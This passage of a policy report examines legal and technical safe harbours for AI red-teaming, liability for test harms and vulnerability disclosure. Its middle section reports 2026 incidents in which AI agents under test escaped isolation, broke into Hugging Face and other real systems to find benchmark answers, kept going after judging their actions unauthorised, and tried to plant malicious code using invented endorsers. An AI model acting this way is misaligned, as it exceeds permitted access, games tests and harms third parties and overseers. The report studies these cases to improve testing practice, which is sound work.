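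Her position would be less clear with Anthropic. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models", and the safe harbour applies to research that follows the policy. Yet Anthropic welcomes reports of jailbreaks on the same page. A researcher who reports one therefore cannot tell from the text whether Anthropic has promised not to sue her for the testing behind her report. Anthropic could settle this by adding one sentence that extends the safe harbour to those reports.

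OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty sets its scope differently. It covers attacks in which planted text hijacks a user's AI agent and makes it leak private information, if the attack works at least half the time. The file study might qualify. A document that fooled the chatbot once in five attempts would not, although a thief who sent it 1,000 times could expect about 200 successes. OpenAI considers rewarding reports of flaws outside its list if they lead directly to user harm and a distinct step would fix them. Biased loan advice harms people but might not qualify, because a developer can rarely fix it with a single change.

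HackerOne's framework for AI research covers probing a model's behaviour, including testing for unintended outputs, safety bypasses and weaknesses in robustness. Companies that run programmes on its platform get the older safe harbour for security research by default, but have to switch on the AI one. Switching it on doesn't open any more of the company's systems to testers. A bank could display HackerOne's badge and still leave its loan chatbot off the list of systems open to testing, so a tester has to check both the badge and the list.

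### Conduct, and showing results to a government

The rules of engagement are much the same at every company. OpenAI, for example, requires testers to use only their own accounts, avoid disrupting its systems and make no threats. If they come across other people's data, they must stop, report it at once and delete their copies. A researcher who runs the file study between two of her own accounts can follow all of these rules.

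Some conditions written for security research don't suit AI evaluation. Anthropic tells testers not to "retain any data that you collect". That makes sense for customer records, but an evaluator has to keep the model's answers to score them and let others check the score. Testers must also be working for the "sole purpose" of finding a vulnerability and reporting it to Anthropic. A researcher who is comparing five companies' models for a journal article, or for CAISI, has another purpose. Testers must also comply with all applicable laws at all times, but a main reason researchers want a safe harbour is that they are unsure whether their tests are lawful.

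A company can resolve much of that doubt by declaring the research authorised. GitHub, the software-hosting company, does this in the safe harbour for its bug bounty, naming the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Anthropic promises not to take legal action but does not call the research authorised. Its wording protects a tester from legal action by Anthropic but gives her less evidence of authorisation to show a prosecutor.

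The confidentiality terms matter most to anyone who works with governments. OpenAI's testers must keep a vulnerability secret until its security team authorises release, which the team aims to do within 90 days. Anthropic asks researchers not to tell the public or any "third party" about a vulnerability until it gives written permission. It says it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing, but it sets no deadline. Neither company makes an exception for governments, so a researcher who sent her results to UK AISI before getting permission would break a condition of her protection, even if UK AISI kept them secret.

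Longpre and colleagues would let researchers publish after an agreed period, usually 90 days, but they don't mention early disclosure to a government either. A company that wants to allow it could add a sentence like this: "You may share your findings and methods in confidence, at any time, with a government body that tests AI systems, and you will not lose protection by doing so." The company could name the bodies. It might reasonably ask to receive the report on the same day, so that it doesn't first hear of a flaw from an official.

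### Who decides what good faith is

Anthropic reserves "final and sole discretion for whether you are acting in good faith", the same words Meta used in 2024. Anthropic softens this by saying it will generally presume good faith in people who follow its rules. It may well mean to apply the clause only to extortionists, but the difficulty is when the clause applies.

If a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith, but it alone decides who has done so, the promise gives a researcher no protection beyond the company's existing goodwill. She needs the promise only when the company wants to sue her, for example because she has embarrassed it, and that is also when it has the strongest reason to find that she acted in bad faith.

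Courts in many American states require a party with discretion under a contract to use it honestly. That gives the researcher an argument, but she would have to make it in court and hire a lawyer, which she had hoped to avoid.

HackerOne advises that the organisation should not make the decision alone. The two sides should try to agree, and if they can't, look to common practice in security research. This is better, but it doesn't say who decides if they also disagree about what common practice is. Such disagreements will often arise in AI. The 2024 paper found that researchers had very different ideas about whether to warn a company before publishing and whether to release the prompts they had used.

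A company could instead promise protection to anyone who follows a list of rules that an outsider can check, such as using only her own accounts and deleting other people's data. To deny someone protection, the company would have to prove that she broke a rule. The promise could name an independent reviewer for cases the rules don't settle. OpenAI's published rules come closer to this. They use the phrase "sole discretion" for the size of a reward, where it does little harm, and deny protection to people who make threats.

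A similar problem arises when a company can change its policy partway through a study. Anthropic may change its policy at any time, though vulnerabilities disclosed before a change stay under the old version. A researcher three months into a study who has not yet reported anything has no such assurance. HackerOne advises protecting research from the moment it begins, whether or not the tester has accepted any terms or filed a report. A company could add that anyone who started under an earlier version may finish under it.

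### Terms of service and other people's lawsuits

A promise not to sue leaves the terms of service in force, so the company can still use them to close an account. The 2024 model text therefore waives any terms that would forbid the research, but only for that research. HackerOne and GitHub include similar limited exemptions. OpenAI gets a similar result by stating that its bounty rules override its other agreements where they conflict. Anthropic's bounty policy has neither provision.

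Third parties, such as a customer whose tax return the file study exposed, can still sue the researcher, and GitHub's *Rules of Engagement* include a plain warning about this. A company can, however, keep its testers' identities confidential. GitHub promises to give identifying details to third parties only with the researcher's written permission.

Longpre and colleagues propose that the company make it known that the research was done in good faith. Companies that adopt HackerOne's framework promise support, which could take the same form. A letter from the system's owner confirming that it had allowed the test could be valuable evidence, but it would not cover the cost of a legal defence. The summary of the 2024 paper uses the word "indemnifying" about research, which normally means covering somebody's losses, but the model text contains no promise to pay. A researcher who needs such a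 promise should ask for it separately and in writing.

### Keeping the account open

A legal safe harbour does not stop a company from closing a researcher's account. The technical safe harbour in the 2024 proposal would commit the company to "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research. The company would also promise to offer an appeal, to restore accounts it had wrongly closed, and not to restrict research because the results might hurt its interests.

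A company has trouble telling a tester from a criminal, since both may send the model the same prompts. Longpre and colleagues propose two ways to distinguish them.

Under the first proposal, universities, nonprofits or government bodies would vet researchers in advance. The paper suggests starting with the partners of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, an American programme that shares computing power and other resources with researchers. The AI company would give each organisation access keys to pass on to people it trusted. The company could trace any misuse to the organisation that issued the key, and that organisation would be responsible. Meta has used the University of Michigan in a similar role for research on its social media data.

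Having outside organisations vet researchers takes the decision away from a company that may dislike the research. But the company still chooses those organisations, and "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" acknowledges that it could pick very few or leave out its critics. The organisations may also be cautious, since a university that is responsible for every access key may refuse the tests most likely to trigger an alarm. The artist whom Midjourney suspended might have found no organisation willing to vouch for him.

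The alternative is a transparent appeal after a suspension. For this to work, the researcher would register her study in advance, giving her name, access key, institution, timetable and the forbidden topics she planned to explore. If the company's monitoring flagged her account, staff would look for her registration and could suspend her if they found none. Otherwise they would check whether she belonged to a recognised institution, whether her prompts matched her plan and whether she had broken the disclosure rules. If they still had doubts, they could suspend the account and explain why to her institution. She could then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, who might have 30 days to decide.

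Thirty days is a long time in such a study because the company may update or retire the model in the meantime. Results from before and after the suspension would then describe different systems. Restoring access within a day or two, while the appeal is pending, would help honest testers more than a perfect decision a month later.

The company also learns from registration what the researcher plans to test. It could fix that one weakness before she starts, or treat her account differently from an ordinary customer's, and her results would then make the model look better than it is. An outside body could prevent this by keeping registrations sealed and opening one only when the company flags the account. The paper does not propose this, but the arrangement would fit its aim of involving independent organisations.

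Companies often point to their invitation-only programmes as a way for outsiders to test safely. These programmes protect the people they admit, on the company's terms. Researchers accepted for OpenAI's biological-risk bounty must sign a non-disclosure agreement, which could prevent them from showing a government anything. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI also commissions work from a network of vetted testers, some of whom contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. Under the earlier definitions, most of these people are second parties.

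### The three texts side by side

Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, and use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models and to systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm, such as a model helping with biological weapons. Under Measure 3.5 of that chapter, signatories give independent outside evaluators free access to their models and promise not to retaliate against them, by legal or technical means, for testing or publishing.

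In return, the evaluators may not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings to threaten anyone. They must also follow the company's published disclosure procedure. The company may not use that procedure to delay publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings. It may delay publication longer only in exceptional cases, for example if publication would materially increase a systemic risk.

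| | 2024 proposal | HackerOne, January 2026 | EU Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Anyone who keeps to the rules | Good-faith researchers testing a system the adopter owns or controls | Outside evaluators who receive access under the Code |
| Flaws covered | Any unwanted behaviour | Unwanted behaviour, including safety bypasses | Systemic risks |
| Lawsuits by the company | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
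| The tester's account | Reasonable efforts not to penalise it, and an appeal | Limited exemption from the terms of service | No technical retaliation |
| Who judges good faith | Not the company alone | Both sides, then common practice | Listed conditions take the place of a general test |
| Claims by third parties | Company makes the good faith known | Company supports the researcher | No promise |
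| Delay before publication | Agreed period, usually 90 days | No standard period announced | 30 business days, longer in exceptional cases |

The Code has the strongest wording of the three on accounts and publication, and it is the only text backed by a regulator. It is also the narrowest, because companies select the evaluators using criteria they publish themselves. A researcher who opens an ordinary account and starts testing is probably not covered, and the loan study would be hard to classify as research on systemic risk. An evaluator who suffered retaliation could complain to the EU's AI Office, which supervises the companies, but she probably could not sue under a code she had not signed.

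The Code has the most adopters among leading developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it in full, and xAI signed only the chapter that contains the promise to evaluators. None of the seven companies in the 2024 comparison is known to have adopted all of the 2024 proposal, though OpenAI has adopted part of it.

In its announcement, HackerOne named Anthropic, General Motors and Goldman Sachs as customers, but it did not name any company that had adopted its AI framework. Anthropic runs its bounty on HackerOne's platform under its own wording, which includes the sole discretion that HackerOne advises against. Researchers can check whether a company has adopted the framework by looking for HackerOne's badge on its programme page.

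HackerOne offers companies a self-interested reason to adopt the statement. Some privacy laws require an organisation to report unauthorised access to personal data, and it may be unclear whether a researcher's test counts. A company has a better argument that no breach took place if it authorised the test in advance. HackerOne says only that the statement "may help", and a company's lawyers would have to check the law that applies to them.

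### What each promise is worth to a researcher

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher is planning a study and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it will land her with a legal bill of $150,000. She also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of losing an account worth $5,000 to her, counting the other projects that depend on it. Her expected losses are:

- Legal bill: 0.01 × $150,000 = $1,500
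- Account: 0.20 × $5,000 = $1,000

A legal safe harbour reduces the first figure but not the second. It will not remove the whole $1,500 unless the company is the only party that might take her to court. Suppose the company accounts for 0.8 of the 1 percentage point of risk, and customers and prosecutors account for the other 0.2. A firm promise from the company is then worth 0.008 × $150,000, or $1,200, and $300 of expected loss remains. If the company alone decides whether she acted in good faith, the promise is worth far less, because the company can set it aside when it wants to sue.

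A technical safe harbour reduces the expected loss from account closure. If a good appeals process cut the chance of permanently losing the account from 20 to 5 per cent, that expected loss would fall from $1,000 to $250. A waiver of the terms of service also helps reduce the expected loss from legal action, because it weakens a claim for breach of contract as well as removing the usual ground for closing an account.

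On these averages the legal risk is only half as large again as the risk to the account. Most people would fear it much more than that, because they could absorb the loss of $5,000 but not of $150,000. Economists often model this by assuming that losing a given share of one's wealth hurts equally at any level of wealth. If the researcher has $200,000 in all, the most she should be willing to pay to be rid of the legal risk is

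$200,000 × (1 − 0.25^0.01) ≈ $2,750,

where 0.25 is the share of her wealth that would survive the bill. That is nearly twice the average loss. The same calculation for the account gives about $1,010, almost exactly the average. If she has only $160,000, the bill would leave her with $10,000, and the sum she should pay to avoid the legal risk rises to about $4,400.

A large laboratory with its own lawyers can treat the legal risk as a cost of roughly $1,500 per study. A doctoral student cannot spread the loss from a lawsuit over hundreds of studies, and her university may decline to defend her. Legal uncertainty therefore discourages the people with the least money most, even if companies rarely sue. For the same reason, a researcher may care a great deal about a legal promise even if every colleague she knows who got into trouble only lost an account.

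### People who claim protection in bad faith

Companies worry that criminals will call themselves researchers. A fraudster whose account was closed for writing scam emails could say he was studying whether the model would write them.

Longpre and colleagues reply that the promise protects conduct, whoever the person is, and that a court or reviewer would judge that conduct afterwards. The fraudster would have to show that he had reported the flaw promptly and harmed nobody. He couldn't show this if he had sent the emails, so the company could still sue him. They take the argument from earlier work on social media research, a field for which the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, had proposed a safe harbour. In a summary of their case published by the institute, they add that present rules put honest people at a disadvantage, because criminals keep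 exploiting weaknesses that researchers are afraid to study.

The reply works well for the legal safe harbour. A lawsuit always comes after the event, so the company loses nothing by waiting to see what the person did. Someone who falsely claimed to be doing research might delay the company, but would not win the case.

The argument is much less convincing for the technical safe harbour. A company closes an account to stop harm that may be under way, and it has to act before anyone can judge the user's conduct as a whole. If a user is extracting instructions for making a pathogen, a finding of bad faith a month later will not undo the disclosure. The paper accepts part of this point, saying that some exemptions may need review in advance. It also says that the effect of its proposals on misuse deserves more empirical study, and it offers no data of its own.

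It is sensible to vary the protection with the danger of the research. For the loan study, a wrong guess about the user's motives would do almost no harm, so the company could leave the account open while it asks questions. For tests involving weapons or live attacks on other people's systems, it could require vetting first and suspend anyone who had skipped it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend a similar approach for auditors, with "targeted safe harbors" for those who comply with established best practice, designed to avoid a gap in liability.

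When a company judges conduct afterwards, even honest testers cannot be certain beforehand that they will pass. HackerOne advises them to ask about borderline cases before they begin, and Anthropic gives an address for such questions. Asking helps only if the company answers, and the 2024 paper reports that OpenAI did not reply to an email asking how its usage policy applied to research. A company could promise to answer within ten working days and, at least for tests that put nobody else at risk, to treat the research as authorised if it misses the deadline.

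## Deciding who answers when a test harms a third party

A company can waive only its own claims, so its promise cannot stop third parties from suing a tester whose work reaches their data or computers. Better drafting would not change this, because nobody can authorise access to someone else's system. Even the support offered under HackerOne's text does not include paying any damages the tester owes.

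This limit mattered less when testers typed prompts one at a time and read each answer. Many tests now use AI agents, which are models that work on a task for hours with tools such as a web browser and can take steps nobody asked for. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and UK AISI acknowledged that agents under test had targeted third parties.

### The cases of 2026

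OpenAI itself ran the most damaging test, in July. Its agents were attempting ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, without the filters that stop customers from using its models this way. They were meant to have no internet access, but they found a way to get it and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the tasks. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on a message board they improvised.

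Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, reported it to the police and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its own agents. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July. OpenAI (2026) later updated that statement to add that the agents had used accounts on four other services and that it was notifying the services' owners.

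Hugging Face has not sued. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said on 31 July that there should be a way to hold companies accountable for such mistakes, but that Hugging Face would not take legal action for now, as The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* reports. Two others have sued OpenAI. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued in California on 29 September, alleging that OpenAI broke the state's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Florida's attorney general is asking a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models "without third-party approved safety guardrails", according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*.

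Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google reached real systems from a test environment that should have been cut off from the internet. The four labs shared a contractor, Irregular, which hosts environments for testing models' hacking skills and is a second party under the definitions used here. Irregular is a Tel Aviv firm with about 35 employees, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*. OpenAI's case at Irregular is separate from the attack on Hugging Face, although some press reports treat them as one.

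Anthropic has published the most detail, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which its model Claude had got into the systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. The prompts had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, so most of the time it mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. In one run, code that Claude published ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company Claude had not set out to attack. Anthropic stopped its cyber tests on 23 July, contacted Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July, and went public on 30 July while still trying to reach one of the organisations.

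Meta learned of its case from Irregular and confirmed it in the first week of August. Google's model, Gemini, had entered three companies' systems in May, and Irregular told Google in late July. Google made sure the three companies knew, but saw no need for a public statement because the model had done them no damage, according to Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*. The press broke the story in September. Google was the last of the four labs to go public (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). There may be more cases, since Irregular declined to say whether the problem had affected its other clients (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*).

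UK AISI, by contrast, had deliberately connected its agents to the internet. In late July it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, after switching off the developers' filters. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions outside the test that were aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and an OpenAI model took the other two. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to vouch for it, but a human maintainer refused the code. AISI's *Incident Report* says the alert came on 28 July and staff stopped every run within an hour. Before publishing the report, UK AISI told GitHub, which hosts the project, and worked with it to notify the users the agent had contacted. AISI found no resulting harm. As far as is publicly known, nobody has sued UK AISI, Irregular or the other three labs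 over these tests.

### Good faith when an agent does the testing

The Justice Department's definition of good-faith research covers both the tester's purpose and how she carries out the test. A person testing by hand decides both, but when an AI agent does the work, the people running the test decide only the purpose and the agent chooses the steps.

If a court considered only what the people intended, all the organisations above would pass, since nobody there is known to have meant to break into anything. But so would any other tester who didn't intend a break-in, however careless. If the court instead treated the agents' conduct as the tester's own, the attack on Hugging Face would not meet the definition, because the agents went in to get the answers to a test, not to get a flaw fixed. Their recorded reasoning would further weaken OpenAI's position, because the attack continued after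 one agent wrote "This is arguably unauthorized".

In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, notes that current American law holds a company liable when an employee breaks into another firm's computers in the course of his job. But an AI system is neither an employee nor a legal person, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to people who access a computer "intentionally". Weil concludes that the victim of a break-in by an AI system would have to show that the company's human staff were negligent.

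The requirement to work in a manner designed to avoid harm gives a court something more definite to judge, because people design the test. The court would look at what those people did to contain the agent, given what they knew.

These events reflect badly on OpenAI. In late May, one of its teams saw agents accessing the internet without permission. In early July, heavy activity by agents knocked out an internal service. The security staff who repaired it did not know about the message board, and the tests resumed. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, the independent organisations that investigated, could not judge those earlier weeks because OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July.

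Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about the internet connection, and neither checked it. Responsibility is harder to decide in UK AISI's case. Open internet access was common in such tests, but the institute had not told its agents what they must not do online, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The institute also concedes that it was too slow to reconsider the risk as models improved. Future testers will have less excuse. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the AFP news agency that proving such an incident was foreseeable "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen".

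Rules of engagement usually require a human tester to stop when she comes across someone else's data, but an agent might not stop. In Anthropic's incidents, the newest model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. An older model, Opus 4.7, reached the same conclusion in all four of its runs and kept going. A safe harbour should therefore require the tester to set up the test so that it can end without the agent's cooperation.

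Since January, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from raising the defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. LASST is relying on the section against OpenAI, but the word "used" would also seem to cover a university researcher who runs an agent built by somebody else. The section removes only that defence, and LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly". That may be why it alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). LASST was not the victim, so the court may first have to decide whether it can sue.

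### Who should bear the loss

In a hypothetical test, an agent has a 1 per cent chance of doing $1 million of damage to outsiders. For $3,000, the tester could isolate it well enough to cut that chance to 0.2 per cent, which would reduce the expected damage from $10,000 to $2,000. A tester who skipped this precaution would probably be negligent, because it costs less than the $8,000 of expected damage it prevents. If she isolates the agent and it gets out and does damage anyway, negligence law leaves the victim with the loss. Under strict liability, the person the law names as responsible pays whether or not the tester isolated the agent.

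Weil would make the developer strictly liable, as the law does with people who keep wild animals. He argues that some danger remains however careful the developer is, and that a victim would struggle to prove carelessness when the developer holds the evidence. In July he wrote that OpenAI's precautions "were not obviously careless". A month later OpenAI disclosed the warning signs described in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which make the case for negligence look stronger than he thought. His argument for strict liability still applies to a developer that has no such warnings or does not publish them.

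Developer liability works less well when someone else runs the test. UK AISI, not Anthropic, decided to give Mythos 5 open internet access. If Anthropic had to pay for every accident of this kind, it would have a good reason to stop lending out models with the filters off, and third-party evaluators would probably lose access before governments did. Bills in Rhode Island and New York, which Weil cites, partly address this. Under these bills, the developer would be liable only if neither the user nor a firm that had adapted the model intended the conduct or was negligent, so a careless evaluator would answer for its own mistakes.

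The evaluator usually knows the test environment best and can fix it most cheaply, which is a good reason to make the evaluator pay for the harm. But it may not have enough money. A research group with $100,000 cannot lose more than that, so in the example isolation would save it only 0.008 × $100,000, or $800, on average. The group has no financial reason to spend $3,000 on isolation, and the victim would recover at most a tenth of the damage.

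Irregular has raised $80 million and could pay more, but its clients could also have checked the connection. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but that statement is not an offer to compensate anyone. A court might divide the damages between a lab and its contractor according to fault. The two could also agree on the division in their contract, and Mondaq's *When AI Becomes The Hacker* advises companies to write containment and indemnity clauses for this purpose.

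If a government body runs a test for the public's benefit, it seems fair for the public to pay for accidents. Otherwise the loss might fall on a volunteer who maintains free software. Britain has allowed people to sue the Crown for its employees' wrongs since 1947, much as they would sue a private employer. The American government also accepts liability for its employees' negligence, but not for decisions that involve policy judgement, and CAISI could argue that designing a test is such a decision. A researcher who runs a test at a government's request should ask for a written promise to cover claims by outsiders, because she cannot assume that the government's own legal position protects her.

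Bolt (2026) reports in *Even After an AI Cyberattack* that Delangue, whose company Hugging Face was the victim, thinks existing cyber laws are likely sufficient. They may be sufficient for Hugging Face, since OpenAI has admitted its part and can afford to pay. The same laws would do little for a victim who cannot tell whose agent was responsible, or who finds that the agent belonged to a group with no money.

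### Conditions a safe harbour could impose

A safe harbour should not cancel the victim's claim for compensation. Critics objected that early versions of California's SB 813 would do this. A statute could instead protect a tester who meets set conditions from prosecution and from damages beyond the victim's actual loss.

| Condition | Which cases it would have addressed | Cost to a small group |
|---|---|---|
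| Isolation from the internet, checked before the test | The Irregular cases and UK AISI's; Hugging Face only if the check had been thorough | Low in money, but some tests become less realistic |
| Live monitoring with an automatic stop | Potentially all of them | Moderate |
| Prompt notice to those affected | None prevented, but earlier repairs for anyone who had not noticed the breach | Low, apart from the legal risk of admitting a breach |
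| Insurance or indemnity | None prevented, but money for anyone with a provable loss | Possibly prohibitive without help |

OpenAI's agents had no direct internet connection, but they got out through an internal service for installing software, so a rule that merely said "no internet" would not have stopped them. The tester should therefore have to try every way out herself before she starts. A much simpler check would have exposed the connection at Irregular. Small groups can afford to seal off their tests, because free software can run an agent's tools on an isolated machine while the researcher's own computer exchanges messages with the commercial model.

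Isolation can make a test less realistic. UK AISI allowed internet access so that its agents could download tools and perform as a capable human attacker would. It now intends to justify that access each time instead of granting it by default, and a safe harbour could require other testers to do the same, with a short list of permitted sites. The tester should also tell the agent which systems are out of bounds, which takes little effort. Anthropic thinks that a clear statement of this kind would probably have kept Claude off the internet. But an instruction cannot replace isolation, because OpenAI's agents carried on even though they suspected that they were outside the permitted scope.

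Monitoring matters because the breaches went unnoticed for so long. UK AISI took about three days to notice its agents' behaviour, OpenAI took eight days from the first intrusion into Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic took about three months. OpenAI's technical report concludes that the guardrails already on its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe. A small group cannot pay someone to watch an agent all night, but it can run tests only while a member is at her desk and set the machine to shut down at the first unexpected connection.

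A statute could require testers to notify the third party within 72 hours, the time Belgium allows for a full report of a flaw. Anthropic identified its three incidents on a Friday and contacted the organisations on the Monday, so it would have been close to the limit. It could not reach one of them, and a tester in that position should be able to tell the national cybersecurity centre instead. A notice is easy to send but may amount to a confession. OpenAI published a detailed account and faces two lawsuits, while Google stayed quiet until the press found out and faces none that are publicly known, though the damage in Google's case was also far smaller. To avoid rewarding silence, the statute could provide that a notice is not an admission of fault, while leaving the victim free to use the facts in it.

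Insurance could correct the weak incentive in the invented example. An insurer that covered the full $1 million would expect to pay out $2,000 on average for an isolated test and $10,000 for one without isolation. If it priced the policies accordingly, the group would save $8,000 in premiums by spending $3,000. Actual premiums would be higher, because the insurer has its own costs and very few past claims to go by. Weil accepts that some risks are too large, or too likely to strike many policyholders at once, for anyone to insure.

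A doctoral student could not pay such a premium for every study, so the insurance requirement should depend on how dangerous the test is. The loan study uses no agent and should need no policy. For riskier tests, lawmakers could adapt the American rules on space launches. A launch company must insure against claims by outsiders up to an amount that the regulator sets, and the government may cover claims above that amount, up to a limit, if Congress provides the money. A lab that hires a small evaluator could agree by contract to cover claims up to the regulator's amount. A third-party evaluator has no such contract, so she would have to rely on her university's insurance or on a public scheme that covered claims from the first dollar.

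## Reporting a finding about an evaluation method

A tester who has followed the rules still has to decide whom to tell about her results, in what order and how soon. After a long dispute, computer security researchers settled on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which usually sets a fixed period, such as 90 days, between private notice and publication. AI researchers have borrowed this procedure, but some of its assumptions don't hold for AI models, and others don't hold when the finding is about a test.

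### The quarrel over secrecy

In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself between computers, disrupted much of the early internet. The Pentagon's research agency responded that month by founding the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. Its staff have since taken reports of security holes and helped the people who can fix them work together, as CERT/CC's *Why We Wrote This Guide* recounts.

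A software company could ignore a private report of a security hole. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer who writes about security, described this in a 2007 essay, *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*. Researchers at first sent the details only to the companies, which did nothing and sometimes threatened to sue. When researchers then announced that a hole existed but withheld the details, the companies called it "theoretical". Schneier wrote that the companies started fixing their software only after researchers began to publish the full details, a practice known as full disclosure.

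His explanation was economic. A security hole mostly hurts the software's users, so the company treats it as a public relations problem, which publicity makes worse. He also thought secrecy protected nobody for long, because criminals find holes themselves.

Microsoft disagreed. In 2001 Scott Culp, who managed its security response centre, called publishing such details "information anarchy" and wanted researchers to stop arming attackers, according to Schneier's *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (2001). Marcus Ranum, another security specialist, thought disclosure was a marketing ploy that had produced only a "grey-market economy in exploits", according to a notice on the Bugtraq mailing list, smcalearney's *seeking comments on disclosure articles* (2007).

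Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the company gets time to act before a security hole is published but knows that publication is coming. In October 2000, CERT/CC announced that it would publish new holes within 45 days, whether or not a fix existed (Menke 2000, *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days*). Schneier accepted this arrangement on the condition that full disclosure remains a real threat. A company's safe harbour can remove that threat if it protects researchers only while they stay silent and sets no date after which they may publish.

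Schneier writes his history as an advocate and gives no figures, but the figures that exist support him. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that outside disclosure greatly sped up companies' repairs. Google's security research team, Project Zero, said in 2020 that companies met its 90-day deadline for fixing 97.7 per cent of the flaws it reported, according to Security Magazine. Google had no comparison group of companies without a deadline, so we can't tell from this figure how many would have acted anyway.

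### From private notice to publication

Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, staff forward a report to the affected companies as soon as practical, including the finder's name unless the finder asks them to leave it out. They normally publish the vulnerability 45 days after the first report, but may publish sooner if attackers are already exploiting it, or later if the fix requires changing an industry standard. They warn the company before they publish, credit the finder and include any objections the company has to their assessment.

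Before publication, CERT/CC may show the report to people it trusts who can help with a solution, including makers of similar products, operators of critical infrastructure and its own sponsors. The Defense Department was funding the centre when Menke wrote about it. A researcher who reports to CERT/CC may therefore also be informing the American government.

Project Zero gives a company 90 days to fix a security flaw before publishing the details. If the company fixes it in time, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install the fix. In July 2025, Willis (2025), a member of the team, announced a trial in which the team publicly names the company, the product and the deadline about a week after reporting a flaw, without giving technical details. A phone maker that uses another firm's chip can then ask that firm about the coming fix. Willis admitted that companies that don't supply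 other manufacturers might get unwelcome attention. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had "mixed feelings" about the change. The team was still adding to its public list in early November 2026, when Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed new reports to Apple with January deadlines.

### What carries over to AI

Private notice, a date fixed in advance and credit for the finder all suit AI research, but the idea of a repair is harder to apply. A programmer can usually remove a security hole by changing some code. A developer who learns that planted documents can mislead its chatbot can retrain the model or add a filter, but this may only make the trick work less often. The finder and the developer therefore have to agree on what counts as fixed. In the file study, they might require the planted document to succeed in fewer than one attempt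 in 1,000. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, they would need about 3,000 attempts with no successes.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can distribute a repair to everyone at once, so users have less need for Project Zero's extra 30 days. This doesn't apply to models that people have already downloaded, because nobody can recall them.

One flaw may also affect many companies. In one extreme case, CERT/CC published a notice about classifiers, programs that sort images or other data into categories. An attacker can use specially altered inputs to fool any classifier trained by gradient descent, the usual method. Notifying the inventors of gradient descent would not have helped, because they had no product to repair, and CERT/CC could not tell which products used the method. Chatbot flaws are seldom so universal, but competitors' chatbots often share them, and the FLARE-AI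 paper by Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to one another.

Many AI failures happen only some of the time. If a prompt defeats the guardrails once in 50 tries, a company employee who tries it ten times has a 0.98¹⁰, or 82 per cent, chance of seeing nothing wrong. She would need 149 tries to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. If the finder reports only that the prompt works, some companies will reject a real flaw. The finder should also report how many times she tried the prompt and how often it worked.

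Publishing test tasks remains risky because a later model may learn the answers from the web, whereas the published details of a security hole can do little harm once users have installed a fix. Someone who reports a finding about a test can publish her results and describe her method while keeping the tasks private. She can also publish a hash of the task files, a short code that changes if anybody alters them. If the owner later opens the files to an auditor, the auditor can use the hash to confirm that they are the ones she used.

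The right person to notify may also be different. If a government's test gives a misleading picture of a model, the government's testers have to fix the test, and the model's developer may have done nothing wrong.

### The 2025 proposal

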